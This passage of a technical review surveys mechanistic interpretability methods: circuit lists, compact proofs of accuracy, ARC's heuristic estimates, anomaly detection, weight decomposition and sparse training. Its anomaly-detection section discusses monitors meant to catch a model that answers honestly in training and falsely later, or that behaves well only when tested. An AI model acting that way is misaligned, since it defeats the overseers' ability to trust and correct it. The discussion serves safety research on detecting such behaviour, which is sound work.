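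A list of sets also leaves out how the pathways interact, so it can't distinguish Redundant from Backup unless researchers record which components are active in the intact network. The list can also be too long to read. If a behaviour needs any ten of 20 components, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. The rule "at least ten of these 20" describes them all, but finding such a rule is a separate task from finding the sets.

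### Proving a minimum level of performance

An explanation can also serve as part of a proof that a network performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote programs that calculate a number b from a network's weights, and proved that the network's accuracy is at least b. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the program uses the value that would lower accuracy the most.

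The two-out-of-three network shows why the explanation doesn't have to be unique. Suppose a researcher knows only that A1 and A2 copy the input x, and lets A3 be either 0 or 1. If x is 1, the total is at least 2 and the output is 1. If x is 0, the total is at most 1 and the output is 0. This proves that the network is always right without explaining A3. A proof using A1 and A3 reaches the same conclusion, and the two proofs don't conflict.

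In Redundant, a proof that explains only A1 guarantees the right output when x is 1 but not when x is 0, because it doesn't rule out A2 being 1. To cover both cases, the researcher has to explain A2 as well. So a proof can leave out a second pathway only where that pathway can't make the output wrong.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends much more to larger numbers (attention grows about 3.4 times for each increase of 1) and copies whatever it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used this explanation to different degrees.

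| Proof | What it relies on | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

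There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The cubic proof avoids checking them all by using the fact that the model is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers. It needs about 4 million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points.

The last two rows differ in how the proof adds up uncertain quantities. Suppose one part of the model contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that uses each part's lowest value, 0 and −10, can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. A researcher who knows that both parts depend on the same y can combine them first and prove that the total is exactly 0. In the real models, a refinement of this kind doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

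A better explanation can therefore lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound, which gives researchers a way to compare rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for assessing any explanation of a network's causal mechanism, because it measures accuracy and simplicity together. Both are needed because brute force gives a perfect bound with no explanation. The bound is true even if the explanation misdescribes the mechanism, so a tight bound from a short proof is evidence that the explanation is faithful but doesn't guarantee it.

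Later work applied the method to harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. The paper argues that earlier explanations of these networks were incomplete, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds on accuracy with shorter proofs. The bounds were close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks, but not all. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Previous researchers had either left the MLP layer unexplained or described it by running every input. The paper explains how the layer computes its output and supports this with a formal proof.

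### Why the proofs don't scale yet

The main obstacle is that worst-case errors build up. In the models that find the largest number, the product of three matrices determines how much attention each number gets. Replacing that product with a simple approximation causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the three errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. The errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but they had no short argument for why. They suspect that for many networks there is no such argument that a person could follow.

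A large language model has many more places for errors to build up, so researchers have certified only smaller pieces so far. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a model. They used a verifier to bound the largest difference between a stand-in and the layer it represents, for every activation in a neighbourhood around a sentence and its paraphrases.

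In GPT-2, the gap grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the stand-ins there support meaningful interpretations. Attacks designed to find large differences also found larger ones in later layers, so the verifier's conservative bounds don't fully explain the growth. Training a stand-in to pass verification cut the certified gap at layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay among the top 20 when someone reworded the sentence.

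That last result may reflect the model as much as the stand-in. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, so its internal computation may change too. These certificates cover only one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet track a range of inputs through a whole language model.

### Estimates in place of proofs

If worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic, one could instead assume that errors behave typically. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has pursued this idea since *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). That paper proposes heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, and new information can change its estimate.

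ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a model whose output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe occurs on one input in 10¹⁸. Finding one by testing random inputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes only a few million. This estimate of the catastrophe rate would be far too low if the three conditions tended to occur together, so the explanation has to include any such connection.

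ARC wants the estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it hasn't managed to define exactly. Roughly, this means working out a network's behaviour from its structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose someone runs a network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time, and the only other information is a rough argument that the average output should be 0. An ordinary estimate of the average would be 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. If the output is always 1, ARC expects a structural reason, and the estimate should change only when someone supplies it. This caution makes sense for a model that might behave well only when tested.

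The estimate adds up the contributions of all the pathways, so an explanation of this kind doesn't have to single one out. It also doesn't have to be readable, because an algorithm would use it. ARC expects that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand.

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how difficult this is even for tiny trained networks. Several of these networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For one with ten parameters, the researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. They also measure, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained, and say they fully understand a network if this is no more than the amount of selection that training applied. For the ten-parameter network they counted about 40 bits, which they think is low enough. They more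 or less understand a network with 32 parameters. For one with 432 parameters, they worked out what five of the 16 neurons do but couldn't turn this into an estimate as good as random testing gives.

Networks with random weights are easier to analyze because training hasn't put structure into them. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them on any inputs. Their method describes each layer's activations with a few statistics, starting with the averages and how pairs of neurons vary together, and calculates how these statistics change from layer to layer.

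For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of random testing with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than random testing. The method was especially good at rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, its typical error was under 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, while random testing with that much computation would usually produce no such events.

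Wu and colleagues consider trained networks an open problem. An estimate could miss a pathway that training created. Suppose the known pathway produces a harmful output once in a million inputs and an unknown one does so once in 10,000. An estimate based only on the known pathway would be about 100 times too low, and 1,000 random tests would have only a 10% chance of revealing the mistake.

ARC hopes to deal with this by recording new structure as it forms during training. One reason is that someone could in principle scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its weights than from its outputs. An ARC researcher describing the current plan admitted that they don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. In 2026, ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimates, but for random networks rather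 than trained ones.

### Did it happen for the usual reason?

ARC also proposes using such explanations to notice when a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show. In the training data, the cameras show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there. On a new input, the system might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The output looks equally good in both cases, so a monitor would have to check whether the usual explanation still applies. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls an input a mechanistic anomaly if the model does well on it for a "different reason" than usual.

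This might make it unnecessary to list every harmful pathway in advance. The monitor would need only a good account of the normal pathways and would flag anything else.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a different reason. Suppose the components of a two-out-of-three network respond to different things, and only A1 and A2 were active on all the training data. A new input then activates A1 and A3. This is an anomaly if the normal explanation is "A1 and A2 are active", but not if it is "at least two of the three are active". Both explanations fit the training data. If A3 responds to the diamond seen from another angle, the first explanation gives a false alarm, but if A3 responds to a fake picture of the diamond, the second misses a theft. Choosing between them requires knowing what A3 responds to, which can't be learned from the number of active components.

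One of ARC's test cases has this form. A model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true, and the monitor has to tell whether the model believes the first or the second. Here both reasons are legitimate, so a good monitor should be able to distinguish them but shouldn't block the answer just because the second reason is new.

A model that always behaves strategically poses a further problem. It may answer honestly in training because honesty serves its goals, then later give a false answer for what is, in one sense, the same reason. ARC hopes a more detailed description would reveal the difference. In training, the model's answers varied with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stayed fixed, but later the decision itself changes. Whether a monitor raises an alarm then depends on whether its explanation treats that decision as variable.

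Even if the two mechanisms differ, there may be no fast way to tell them apart, as ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models deliberately trained to have oddities. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none did across all the models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but not where the stakes are high.

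ARC's researcher wrote that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC is concentrating on why models perform well at all. It would need to know this before it could tell when the reason had changed.

### Splitting up the weights

A monitor needs a definition of what counts as one mechanism before it can detect an unusual one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, but the mechanisms that compute those features are in the network's weights. This is one reason to divide up the weights instead of the activations.

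Another example comes from the toy network in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*. Several sets of nodes passed the basic tests of sufficiency and necessity, but one was clearly the best after testing what the rest of the network could do without each set. The nodes in that set could be connected in several ways, however, and all the leading versions got the same score. The paper concludes that methods based on activations may have reached their limit there, and turns to the weights.

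*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) raises a similar objection to methods based on activations, which can split one feature into several and so give no standard way to divide a model into parts. It describes an alternative that began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced a method for dividing a network's weights into pieces. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the compute the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. Their version also recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks more accurately.

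The requirement that the pieces add up to the weights rules out many rival accounts, but not all. Consider a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged, so its weights are

W = [1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Here are two ways to split W into two simple pieces:

W = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

W = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

The first split has one piece for each number. The second has one piece for what the two numbers have in common and one for how they differ. Both add up to W exactly. If the layer usually receives inputs such as (3, 0) or (0, 5), the first split needs one piece per input and the second needs two, so the method selects the first. If the inputs are usually like (3, 3) or (5, −5), it selects the second. If both numbers vary freely, both splits need two pieces and the requirement doesn't favor either. The data can therefore settle some choices that the weights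 leave open, but different data may lead to a different answer.

For redundant pathways, the method has a clear advantage over a circuit search, which can leave out A2 in Redundant. The pieces must include the weights of both A1 and A2, or they would have the wrong sum. But the method could still attribute an output entirely to either component, so it can list all the parts without identifying which of two redundant parts was responsible.

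By October 2026, the method worked on small language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the method can also divide attention layers into parts with specialised functions and show how they interact, which earlier methods did poorly. According to the paper, larger models will probably require further improvements and may reveal unforeseen problems. Researchers could measure how much the method reduces the number of rival accounts by repeating Méloux and colleagues' count on networks small enough to try every possible division.

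### Training networks to be simpler

The methods so far explain existing networks. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI instead trained networks to be easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each component connects to only a few others.

The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that predicted text about equally well, and looked for the smallest circuit in each model for each of a set of simple tasks. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. Removing a circuit's components from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, even though they were a tiny fraction of the model. This is good evidence that the model had no separate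 backup for the whole task.

Showing that a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, and that removing it stops the behaviour, isn't evidence that it is the only such circuit. In the two-out-of-three network, all three pairs of components meet both conditions. To check for other circuits, the researchers would have to search again for ones that avoid some of the first circuit's connections.

The advantage also extends to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether people could explain individual weights in sparse models, including one trained on computer code. People could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. The zero weights need no explanation, so much of a sparse model can be described weight by weight.

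Forcing most of a model's weights to zero makes it less capable, and the follow-up paper describes the resulting sparse models as keeping only some ability to model language. A developer is therefore unlikely to replace a leading model with a sparse one. Gao's team also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two at each layer. The combined system still has to predict text well when some layers come from one model and some from the other. Researchers could use the bridges to study the dense model through the sparse one, but they would have to check that the dense model uses the same mechanism, because the sparse layers or the bridges could also produce a matching output.

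*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 study, examines what makes circuits unique by counting the circuits that give the same outputs in small networks trained on logic tasks. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the total size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Widening the hidden layers greatly increased the number of equivalent circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks converged on a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits for it. This fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that networks with more to compute have fewer explanations for each task.

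These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because one study measured the size of the circuits and the other counted them. A network could have a single large circuit or a hundred small ones. The training methods also differ. A penalty on weights only discourages connections, while OpenAI's training forces most of them to be exactly zero, which might remove more duplicates. But a smaller circuit isn't necessarily more likely to be the only one. The result on width is also discouraging for explaining language models, which are much wider than the networks in the study.

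### Which claims each form can support

The methods answer different questions, so researchers should choose between them according to the claim they want to make.

| Form of explanation | Claim it could support | Main limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| List of sufficient sets and blocking sets | These pathways exist, and removing this set stops the behaviour. | It covers only the components and kinds of ablation that researchers tried. |
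| Proven bound | Failures are no more common than this on the stated inputs. | Proofs for whole models cover only very small ones. |
| Mechanistic estimate | Failures are probably about this common, even if nobody has seen one. | It works for random networks and very small trained ones. |
| Anomaly detection | This output came about in an unfamiliar way. | There is no agreed definition of a different reason. |
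| Decomposed weights | These parts add up to the whole network. | Redundant parts can still share or swap the credit. |
| Sparse training | This small circuit is enough for the behaviour, and the model needs it. | The claim applies to the sparse model, and other circuits may pass too. |

One well-tested member of a list is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but not that one is absent. A proven bound is the only form of explanation in the table that covers pathways nobody has found. It does so by allowing for the worst case in every unexplained part, which makes it loose. The cubic proof for the models that find the largest number guarantees only that they make errors on at most 4.7% of inputs, while their actual error rate is about 0.08%. A developer couldn't use a bound that loose to show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses.

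An estimate could in principle reach such low rates, but it would give up the protection against unknown pathways. ARC plans to watch a model's training to try to recover some of that protection. Until this works for trained networks, a developer who reports an estimated failure rate should also report which structure the estimate includes, so that others can look for pathways it leaves out.
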